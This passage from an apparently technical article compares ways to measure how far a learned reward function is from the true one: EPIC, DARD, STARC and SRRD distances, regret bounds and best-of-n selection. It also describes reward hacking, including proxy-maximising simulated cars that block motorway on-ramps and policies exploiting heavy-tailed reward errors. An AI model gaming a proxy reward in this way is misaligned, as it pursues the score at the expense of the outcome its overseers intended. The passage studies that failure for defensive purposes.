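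for some positive number a and any constants b(x). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for all of them. In the medical example, a learned reward that gives every improvement a value of 1 has in effect used a different multiplier for the medical prompt, and that is why it picks the wrong model.

So neither an average of separate within-prompt correlations nor a pooled correlation is suitable for choosing between models. In the medical example, the within-prompt correlation would be 1 for every prompt. Landesberg used a better measure, which subtracts each prompt's average from both sets of scores and then calculates one correlation over all the responses. Subtracting the averages removes the constants, but the correlation still depends on how the sizes of differences compare across prompts. For the medical example it is 0.58, which correctly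 indicates a problem.

Sun and colleagues suggest that people compare responses to different prompts, and show that under certain assumptions this produces fewer labelling errors, because the differences in utility tend to be larger. Such comparisons would also determine the constants b(x). But by the same theorem, preferences over models do not determine whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program, because b(x) can take any value. A person could only answer by some other standard. Asking which of two improvements is worth more, one to the poem or one to the program, would give the missing information about sizes.

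The constants do matter when developers use a reward model to select training data from a pool that covers many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. They then kept the 30% of responses that each model scored highest and checked how helpful people had rated them, on a scale from 0 to 4. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

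They also took six published reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and random selection would have given 2.83, so the largest drop removed most of the benefit of using the model. That drop was in one of the three models trained only on comparisons, which in theory don't determine how high a prompt's scores are overall. The overall levels these models learned were evidently not arbitrary, perhaps because a network that learns what good responses have in common applies it across prompts.

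The constants were also unreliable. On a second dataset, the average human rating hardly varied from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a language model on the responses selected with and without the subtraction, and found no difference in a preliminary comparison.

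## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

The examples so far have involved single decisions, such as choosing one flat or one response to a prompt. Many systems instead make a series of decisions in which each affects the next, and their reward functions score every step. Two reward functions can score the steps very differently and still lead to the same overall preferences, so an ordinary correlation between the scores can be misleading. Researchers have built several distances that allow for this, and have proved for most of them that a small distance bounds regret, though the bounds are often loose.

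### Decisions in sequence

Suppose the flat-hunter now rents by the month. They live in either a poor flat or a good one, and each month they stay or try to move to the other. An attempt to move to the good flat succeeds half the time, while an attempt to move to the poor flat always succeeds because nobody else wants it. The reward is 1 for a month that ends in the good flat and 0 for a month that ends in the poor one.

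This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has states s (here, the two flats), actions a (stay or move), and a probability of reaching each next state s' from a given state and action. These probabilities and the starting state make up the environment. A reward function R(s, a, s') scores each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a policy π is its expected total discounted reward:

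$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward next month counts 90% as much as the same reward this month, so staying in the good flat forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

### Different rewards, same preferences

Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as with any utility function.

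Another is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The amount potential shaping adds when an agent enters a state cancels the amount it subtracts when the agent leaves one step later. Over an endless sequence, only the potential of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

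The table shows the rental reward and two shaped versions of it, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 for the poor flat.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped, potential of good flat = 10 | Shaped, potential of good flat = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor to good | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Good to good | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Good to poor | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The last column ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, although the correlation between the two over the four transitions is −0.62. It gives 10 for leaving the good flat and −8 for moving back, so leaving and returning earns at most 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 over two months, while staying earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

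The third change is redistribution over next states. Only the average reward for taking an action in a state affects a policy's value, so how that average is divided among the possible outcomes doesn't matter. When an attempt to leave the poor flat succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to 0.5 either way, or to 0 for success and 1 for failure. This equivalence depends on the environment. If attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the three averages would be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Rewards for impossible transitions, such as staying in the poor flat and ending up in the good one, can take any value.

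Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, restate their earlier theorem that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

Mean squared difference doesn't account for any of this. It is 45.5 between the true reward and the first shaped version, but only 2 between the true reward and its negative, which ranks every policy in the opposite order.

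### EPIC: removing the shaping, then correlating

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the first distance designed to deal with the problem. They wanted to predict how a learned reward would perform in untested environments. Training a policy and watching it can't do this, because some errors don't show in its behaviour while the best option is available. The learned function Y had errors of this kind, since it got only the poor flats wrong.

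EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that has no shaping left in it, a step called canonicalisation. Let S and S' be states drawn independently from some distribution, and let A be a randomly drawn action. The standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The terms in the brackets estimate the potentials from the rewards themselves. Shaping that raises the potential of s lowers every reward for leaving s, including the average of R(s, A, S'), so subtracting that average restores what the shaping removed. The average of R(s', A, S') similarly corrects for the potential of the state reached, and the last term removes any constant.

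In the rental example, suppose both states are equally likely. Under the first shaped reward, the average reward is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for transitions starting in the poor flat and (0 − 10)/2 = −5 for those starting in the good flat, so the overall average is 0. The standard form for moving from poor to good is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The standard forms for all four transitions, in the order of the table, are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and they are the same for all three columns.

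The next step is to draw transitions from a "coverage distribution", calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and convert it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The square root magnifies small departures from perfect correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 already gives a distance of 0.22.

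The distance is a pseudometric. It is symmetric, it can be 0 for functions that are not identical, and the distance between two functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues point out that this last property saves work when the true reward is hard to evaluate. One can fit a stand-in to the true reward once and compare every learned reward with the stand-in. If the stand-in has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward and a learned reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the stand-in, both distances are 0.1. The learned reward is then at most 0.2 from the true reward, so their correlation is at least 0.92.

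### How much the EPIC bound guarantees

The main theorem limits regret. Let $\pi_A$ be the best policy under the true reward $R_A$, and $\pi_B$ the best policy under the learned reward $R_B$. Then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution, so it is at most 1 when every reward is between -1 and 1. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions the two policies produce. At every step, the probability of each transition under either policy must be at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. The regret goes to 0 as the distance does, and the theorem holds in any environment where such a K exists.

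In practice the guarantee is weak. If γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and K and the norm are both 1, the bound is 160 times the distance. Total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so regret can never exceed 20. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.969.

Each policy's total discounted reward lies within $K\lVert R_A\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ of zero, so regret can't exceed twice that amount. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only when the distance is below 1/8, whatever the discount, the norm and K.

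K = 1 is also unrealistically favourable, because it requires both policies to reproduce the coverage distribution exactly at every step, so they earn the same total and there is no regret to bound. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, there are 400 possible transitions. If a policy's first transition is certain, K has to be 400, and the correlation would need to exceed 0.9999998.

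K is large when the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the policies make, and reward errors on those transitions can lead to bad policies. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward function that matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward was higher than at the actual goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was small when the transitions came from random or expert behaviour, because neither went near the spot, but policies trained on this reward function did badly. The distance was large when they mixed the two kinds of behaviour, which reached more of the environment.

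Skalse and colleagues, who proposed the STARC distances below, point out that the theorem's proof also needs the coverage distribution to match the one used for canonicalisation, in which S and S' are independent. EPIC's definition allows the two distributions to differ, but some of the theoretical results then fail. Matching them means sampling many transitions that can't happen.

### DARD: keeping to transitions that can happen

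Impossible transitions also cause a practical problem, because they never appear in the data used to train a learned reward function. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network trained on real robot movements will still assign a reward to this, but the number will be more or less arbitrary, and EPIC averages over many such numbers.

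Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. Let S' now be a state that could follow s, and S'' one that could follow s'. The standard form becomes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

and the rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's. Shaping still cancels. The method requires the environment to remain much the same after deployment, so it gives up the generality that Gleave and colleagues wanted. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, as when a robot acts in tiny time steps and its reward is its distance from a goal. Once the method has subtracted the neighbouring rewards, little remains except noise in the learned function. They proved no regret bound.

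DARD doesn't entirely avoid impossible transitions either. The last term of the formula pairs S' with S'', a state that could follow s' but may be unable to follow S'. Skalse and colleagues show with a three-state example that these impossible transitions can make DARD assign a positive distance to equivalent reward functions. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1, whichever of two actions the agent takes. Both reward functions give 0 for every possible transition, so they are equivalent, since every policy earns 0 under both. For impossible transitions, one function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. If states and actions are equally likely and γ = 0.9, the correlation between the standard forms is −0.993 and the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum of 1.

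The case is less damaging than it looks, because its correlation is calculated from samples that include impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues took their samples from policies running in the environment, which produce only possible transitions. With such samples, both standard forms in this example would be 0 everywhere and the correlation would be undefined. The last term could still cause errors in environments where different actions lead to different states.

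Skalse and colleagues object more generally that DARD's standard form, unlike EPIC's, is not always a shaped version of the original reward. A shaped version ranks policies in the same way as the original. Applying the DARD formula a second time can also change the result, which suggests that it doesn't really produce a standard form.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. Each one removes from both functions everything that doesn't affect how they rank policies in a given environment, then measures the distance between what remains.

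The canonicalisation step has to remove redistribution over next states as well as shaping. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy π and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards under that policy. The standard form is then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big],$$

where S' is a next state drawn with the environment's actual probabilities. The result is the gain from taking action a once and following π afterwards, compared with following π from the start.

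In the rental example, let the fixed policy be to stay every month. Under the true reward, the poor flat then has value 0 and the good flat has value 10. Staying in either flat has a gain of 0. Trying to move from the poor flat has a gain of 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5, and moving out of the good flat has a gain of −10. The shaped rewards in the table produce the same two numbers, 5 and −10. A reward that gives 0.5 for any attempt to leave the poor flat, successful or not, also produces them. A reward function for this problem has eight entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but only these two numbers affect the ranking of policies.

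The normalisation step divides the standard form by its norm, which removes any difference of scale. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised forms. Each step can use various norms. Skalse and Abate use a version that takes the equivalent form of each reward function with the smallest sum of squares, scales it to length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between the two forms, so that distances run from 0 to 1.

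When a system gives a single response to each prompt, nothing follows the response, so the fixed-policy formula simplifies. If the fixed policy draws responses at random, the formula subtracts each prompt's average reward. Landesberg did the same subtraction before calculating a correlation over all responses.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Formally, some fixed number U above 0 must satisfy the following inequality for every choice of $R_1$ and $R_2$, whenever two policies have $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$:

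$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the true reward lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward $R_2$. The bracket is the range of achievable true reward, from the worst policy to the best. Dividing regret by such a range makes the result independent of scale, as it did for the five flats.

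A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that the learned reward can lead someone badly astray. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any $R_1$ and $R_2$, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ has

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

The distance must also be 0 when both reward functions are indifferent between all policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions, so the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

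A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function can be represented as an arrow, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. Any part of the arrow perpendicular to the whole solid has no effect on how the reward function ranks policies. Shaping and redistribution change only that part, and scaling changes only the arrow's length. The ranking therefore depends only on the direction of the arrow's projection onto the solid, and every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between two such projections.

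If the angle is 0, every pair of policies has the same order under both rewards. Otherwise, a small circle fits inside the solid, in the plane of the two projected arrows. The two policies at opposite ends of the diameter perpendicular to the learned arrow have equal value under the learned reward, but their values under the true reward differ by an amount that grows with the sine of the angle. This difference gives the lower limit on worst-case regret. The upper limit holds because two standardised reward functions that are close together give every policy similar totals, so they can order two policies differently only if those policies have similar values.

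The theorems don't specify the sizes of U and L, which depend on the environment. Suppose a learned reward for the rental example is correct except for a mistaken bonus of 5 for leaving the good flat. Its standard form is 5 and −5, while that of the true reward is 5 and −10. The angle between them is 18 degrees, and with the fixed-policy formula and the 0-to-1 scale, the STARC distance is only 0.16. But the best policy under the learned reward is to move every month to collect the bonus repeatedly. Starting in the poor flat, this policy has a true value of 3.4. The best possible value is 9.1 and the worst is 0, so the tenant loses 62% of the achievable range. U must therefore be at least 3.9 in this environment, so a distance of 0.16 doesn't guarantee a small loss.

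Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete are within constant factors of each other, and on this basis they call STARC "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. That claim is too strong when the task is to choose between two learned rewards, because two STARC distances can be within constant factors of each other and still rank the rewards differently. In simulations, some STARC distances tracked regret better than others.

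Their definition of regret is also strict because it covers every pair of policies, including bad ones that no competent optimiser would choose. A learned reward can lead to the best policy and still have a large STARC distance because it ranks poor policies wrongly, much as Y did with the flats. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition might permit more lenient distances.

### Is EPIC's bound the right kind?

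Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, is one of the co-authors. The disagreement between the two papers is over what a distance should guarantee.

The proof that EPIC is unsound starts with two opposite reward functions and adds the same large, irrelevant reward to both. In the rental example, the two functions are the true reward and its negative, and the added reward is 100 for a successful attempt to leave the poor flat and -100 for a failed one. Attempts succeed half the time, so the added reward averages zero and the two functions still rank all policies in opposite orders. But with uniform coverage, the shared reward raises their correlation to 0.99985, so their EPIC distance is only 0.009.

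This is consistent with the EPIC theorem, whose bound grows with the size of the rewards. Here the norm is about 50, so the bound is at least 70, while the best and worst policies differ by only 9 in return. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be compared with the achievable range, because a loss of 9 is the largest possible in this case.

EPIC's defenders can reply that the two functions are opposites only when attempts succeed exactly half the time. If the success rate rose to 60%, the addition would be worth an average of 20 per attempt. Both functions would then strongly favour trying to leave the poor flat, and would agree about most of what mattered. EPIC compares rewards without assuming a particular environment, and these two are similar across environments in general.

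Gleave and colleagues also do not claim a lower bound on regret, and they argue that no distance can give one that holds in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies are equally good and even the worst reward function causes no regret. STARC distances can be complete only because each is defined for one environment.

One of the criticisms does apply across all environments. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for a failed attempt to leave the poor flat and 0.1 for a successful one, a second swaps these two values, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the success rate, both rank policies by how often they try to leave, with later attempts discounted, so the two functions are equivalent in every environment. Yet with uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is 0.70, about the same as for two unrelated functions.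 A large EPIC distance is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is bad.

STARC is the better choice when the environment is known or can be sampled. Skalse and colleagues say that dependence on the environment is not a meaningful limitation, because the distance can be recalculated for any new environment. But this requires access to the new environment before deployment, and EPIC was meant for cases without that access. A STARC distance from the old environment is a poor substitute, because for any reward function there is another at distance 0 in one environment and far away in a different one, a fact that Skalse and Abate's results rely on. The same can happen when only the discount factor changes.

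### When the data cover few transitions

All these distances need rewards for many transitions, and a dataset may contain only a few. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of an agent on a 10 × 10 grid. The grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and finishing squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. One can still calculate the missing rewards, however unreliable, if the reward function is available as a program, but not from a record of observed rewards alone.

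EPIC's standard form for a reward becomes less accurate when transitions are missing. In a small example with eight states, the underlying reward was 1 for every transition, disguised by random shaping with potentials of up to 20 in size, so the correct standard form was always 0. EPIC produced 0 in all 1,000 simulations with every transition present. The standard deviation of its result rose to 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were missing. The usual estimate adds up the rewards for the available transitions but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so the shaping no longer cancels.

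Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four terms to the standard form. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward for moving from X to Y, with actions drawn at random. Then

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {}& R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4) \\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

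Here $S_1$ contains the states that follow s', and $S_2$ those that follow s. $S_3$ contains all the starting states in the data, and $S_4$ the states that follow them. $S_5$ contains the states that follow $S_1$, and $S_6$ those that follow $S_2$. The three averages on the first line serve the same purpose as EPIC's, but they use only next states that can follow. Alone, they would leave some shaping behind, because the states that follow s differ from those that follow s'. The four averages on the second line cancel the remaining shaping. Only $\bar R(S_3,S_6)$ and $\bar R(S_4,S_5)$ pair states that might not follow one another, and the data should contain at least some of the transitions they need. The distance is again the Pearson distance between standard forms.

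Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret approaches 0 as the SRRD distance approaches 0. They also compare how much shaping each method fails to remove when data are missing, but that analysis assumes almost no transitions are missing from the terms that follow the environment's real dynamics. This assumption favors SRRD because it has more of these terms than EPIC or DARD.

They tested SRRD in seven settings, including grids, the video game StarCraft II and a set of hospital records. It did better than EPIC and DARD at rating rewards from the same agent as similar and rewards from different agents as dissimilar. In one test, they inferred reward functions from agents' behaviour and used the distances to identify which agent each function came from. These results support using SRRD to group reward functions, but telling agents apart is a different task from predicting how much true reward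 a learned function would lose.

They did not base SRRD on STARC because of the computation STARC requires. The fixed-policy formula needs the value of every state under that policy, and they argue that estimating those values can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the computation modest, since the policy never has to improve and can act at random. With N sampled transitions and M sampled state-action pairs, SRRD's own running time grows with NM², as DARD's does, whereas EPIC's grows with the larger of NM and M².

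## How choosing the top-scored option exposes errors that averages hide

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC are loose because they allow for the worst possible errors. When errors are well behaved, a correlation predicts regret exactly. It is less reliable when errors are rare and large, because these barely affect an average over all options, but choosing the highest-scored option selects for them.

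### When every measure agrees

Suppose the true utilities of a large set of options are normally distributed, and each learned utility is the true one plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let r be the Pearson correlation between the true and learned utilities, each measured in standard deviations from its average.

Draw two options at random. The difference between their true utilities and the difference between their learned utilities also have correlation r, so in standard deviations they can be written as

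$$D = X, \qquad \hat D = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Y,$$

where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D is positive for half of those directions, and $\hat D$ is positive for another half, turned from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The signs disagree in two wedges of that angle, which make up a share arccos(r)/π of the full circle. The rest is the pairwise accuracy, and Kendall's tau is twice that minus one:

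$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the same formula for tau, and gives (6/π)·arcsin(r/2) for Spearman's rho in large samples.

Options with a learned score of s have an average true utility of rs. Let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. In best-of-n sampling, the highest learned score averages $m_n$, so the chosen option's true utility averages $r\,m_n$. Choosing by true utility instead would give an average of $m_n$. Best-of-n sampling therefore achieves a fraction r of the possible gain over a random choice for any n, and its average regret is $(1-r)\,m_n$.

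| Pearson correlation r | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Share of gain kept | Regret, best of 10 | Regret, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The choice of measure hardly matters here. Each column depends only on r, so every measure ranks competing learned utilities in the same order, and any one measure determines the others. For example, a pairwise accuracy of 75% implies a correlation of 0.71 and therefore 71% of the gain.

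### One bad option in a thousand

Now take 1,000 options with standard normal true utilities, and suppose the learned utility is exactly right for 999 of them. The remaining option has a true utility of 0, which is average, but a learned utility of 5. The error adds 25 to a sum of squared scores that would otherwise be about 999, so the correlation is

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{999}{999+25}} \approx 0.99.$$

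The bad option outscores about 500 options that are better than it, but there are 499,500 pairs in all, so pairwise accuracy is still 99.9%. With normally distributed errors, a correlation this high would mean a regret of about 0.04. Here the regret is about 3.2, because the top-scored option is the bad one, which is worth 0, no more than a random choice is worth on average.

The loss depends on how many options the person looks at. If they see n of the 1,000, picked at random, the chance that the bad option is among them is n/1,000, and the average true utility of their choice is $(1 - n/1000)\,m_n$. This average is 1.52 for n = 10, 2.26 for n = 100, 1.52 for n = 500, and 0 for n = 1,000. It rises until n is a little over 100, then falls. Pairwise accuracy corresponds to n = 2, where the bad option is present only 0.2% of the time.

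Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for this. Let Q(q) be the average true utility of responses at quantile q of the learned scores, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. The average true utility from best-of-n sampling is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(q)\, n\, q^{\,n-1}\, dq.$$

The weight $nq^{n-1}$ is uniform when n = 1 and concentrates near q = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. They also show that an error confined to the top share δ of scores can change $V_n$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true utilities, so it has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

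### When an extreme score usually means a large error

A single planted mistake is artificial, but some kinds of random error have the same effect. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose half of all flats are worth 2 and half are worth 0. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a flat that scores 3 has a 98% chance of being worth 2, and a flat that scores 10 is almost certain to be. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the chance is 90% at a score of 3, 70% at 10 and 52% at 100. To score 100, a flat worth 2 needs an error of 98 and a flat worth 0 needs an error of 100, and these errors are almost equally likely.

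Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this more generally for errors that are independent of the true utility. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the error has a much heavier tail than the true utility, the average true utility of the options that reach a required score falls back to that of a random option as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true utility has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

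Developers who train a language model on a reward model often penalise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, but this safeguard doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score, however high, with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, most of the distributions looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

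Even when errors are light-tailed, choosing the top-scored option can fail to find very good options if the size of the error depends on the true utility. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for options worth between −1 and 1 but zero for all others. Very high scores come almost entirely from options in that middle range. Kwa and colleagues say the average true utility of the top-scored options approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same score. With either value, the selected options are mediocre even though far better ones exist. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why language models trained hard on a reward model eventually get worse.

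Right and wrong answers to a problem are a simple case. Suppose the scores of both are normal, with a higher average $\mu_c$ for correct answers but a larger spread $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the n at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one:

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

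Suppose correct answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 73% of the time, and n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, a correct answer still wins 71% of the time, but n* is about 7. The approximation puts both crossings too early, but the large difference between them is real, even though pairwise accuracy differs by only about two percentage points.

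*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simulation to show how large the loss can be even when nobody chooses the errors by hand. The simulation drew 100,000 settings for a simple content recommender and scored each with a model that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's stated preferences. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true values. If the errors had been independent and normal, picking the top score would have kept 80% of the gain. Instead, the top-scored setting was worth 986, while the best was worth 56,539.

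### What a correlation can guarantee

Correlation does support a guarantee if the new policy stays close to the one under which someone measured the correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy $\pi_0$, such as a language model before reward training. They require the learned reward $\hat R$ to have a positive correlation r with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the base policy, and let J be a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Then for any new policy π that never does anything the base policy never does,

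$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma} \ge \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The χ² term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Each state-action pair has a ratio, its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one, and χ² is the average squared distance of that ratio from 1, under the old policy. If the new policy always gives a response that the old policy gave with probability p, χ² equals 1/p − 1, which is large when that response was rare.

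The proof starts by measuring each reward in standard deviations from its average. The learned reward then equals r times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any gain in learned reward beyond the remainder's largest possible contribution must come from the true reward.

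*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that can test the bound. A model gives three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between true values and learned rewards under the starting policy is 0.88, yet the third response, which is the worst, has the highest learned reward. For a policy that always gives the first response, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.09, and the actual improvement is 0.16. For a policy that always gives the third, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.37, and the actual loss is 0.34.

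Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If g is the gain in learned reward in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

For the same two policies, this guarantees an improvement of 0.11 and a loss of no more than 0.34.

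For the 1,000 options, with a random choice as the base policy, the bound guarantees a gain of 0 from always taking the top-scored option, and the actual gain is also 0. The example is therefore as bad as a correlation of 0.99 allows. If the person instead draws at random from the 100 highest-scored options, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.36, and the actual gain is 1.74. Drawing this way gives up some of the possible gain in exchange for protection against the bad option.

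Laidlaw and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the right-hand side may be negative for every policy worth considering. The theorem also assumes that r is known. Someone who estimated r from 100 of the 1,000 options would miss the bad one 90% of the time, and would then find a correlation of 1 and wrongly conclude that nothing could go wrong. EPIC has the same weakness when its coverage distribution is too narrow. The correlation doesn't limit the error for anything the base policy never does.

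In one of their experiments, self-driving cars joined simulated traffic. The true reward penalised commuting time, and the stand-in reward was average speed, which correlated with it under ordinary driving. Cars trained only to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on it could move freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Training with a χ² penalty raised the true reward to −1,150, but this was with the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required the true reward.

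### Measures that give more weight to the top

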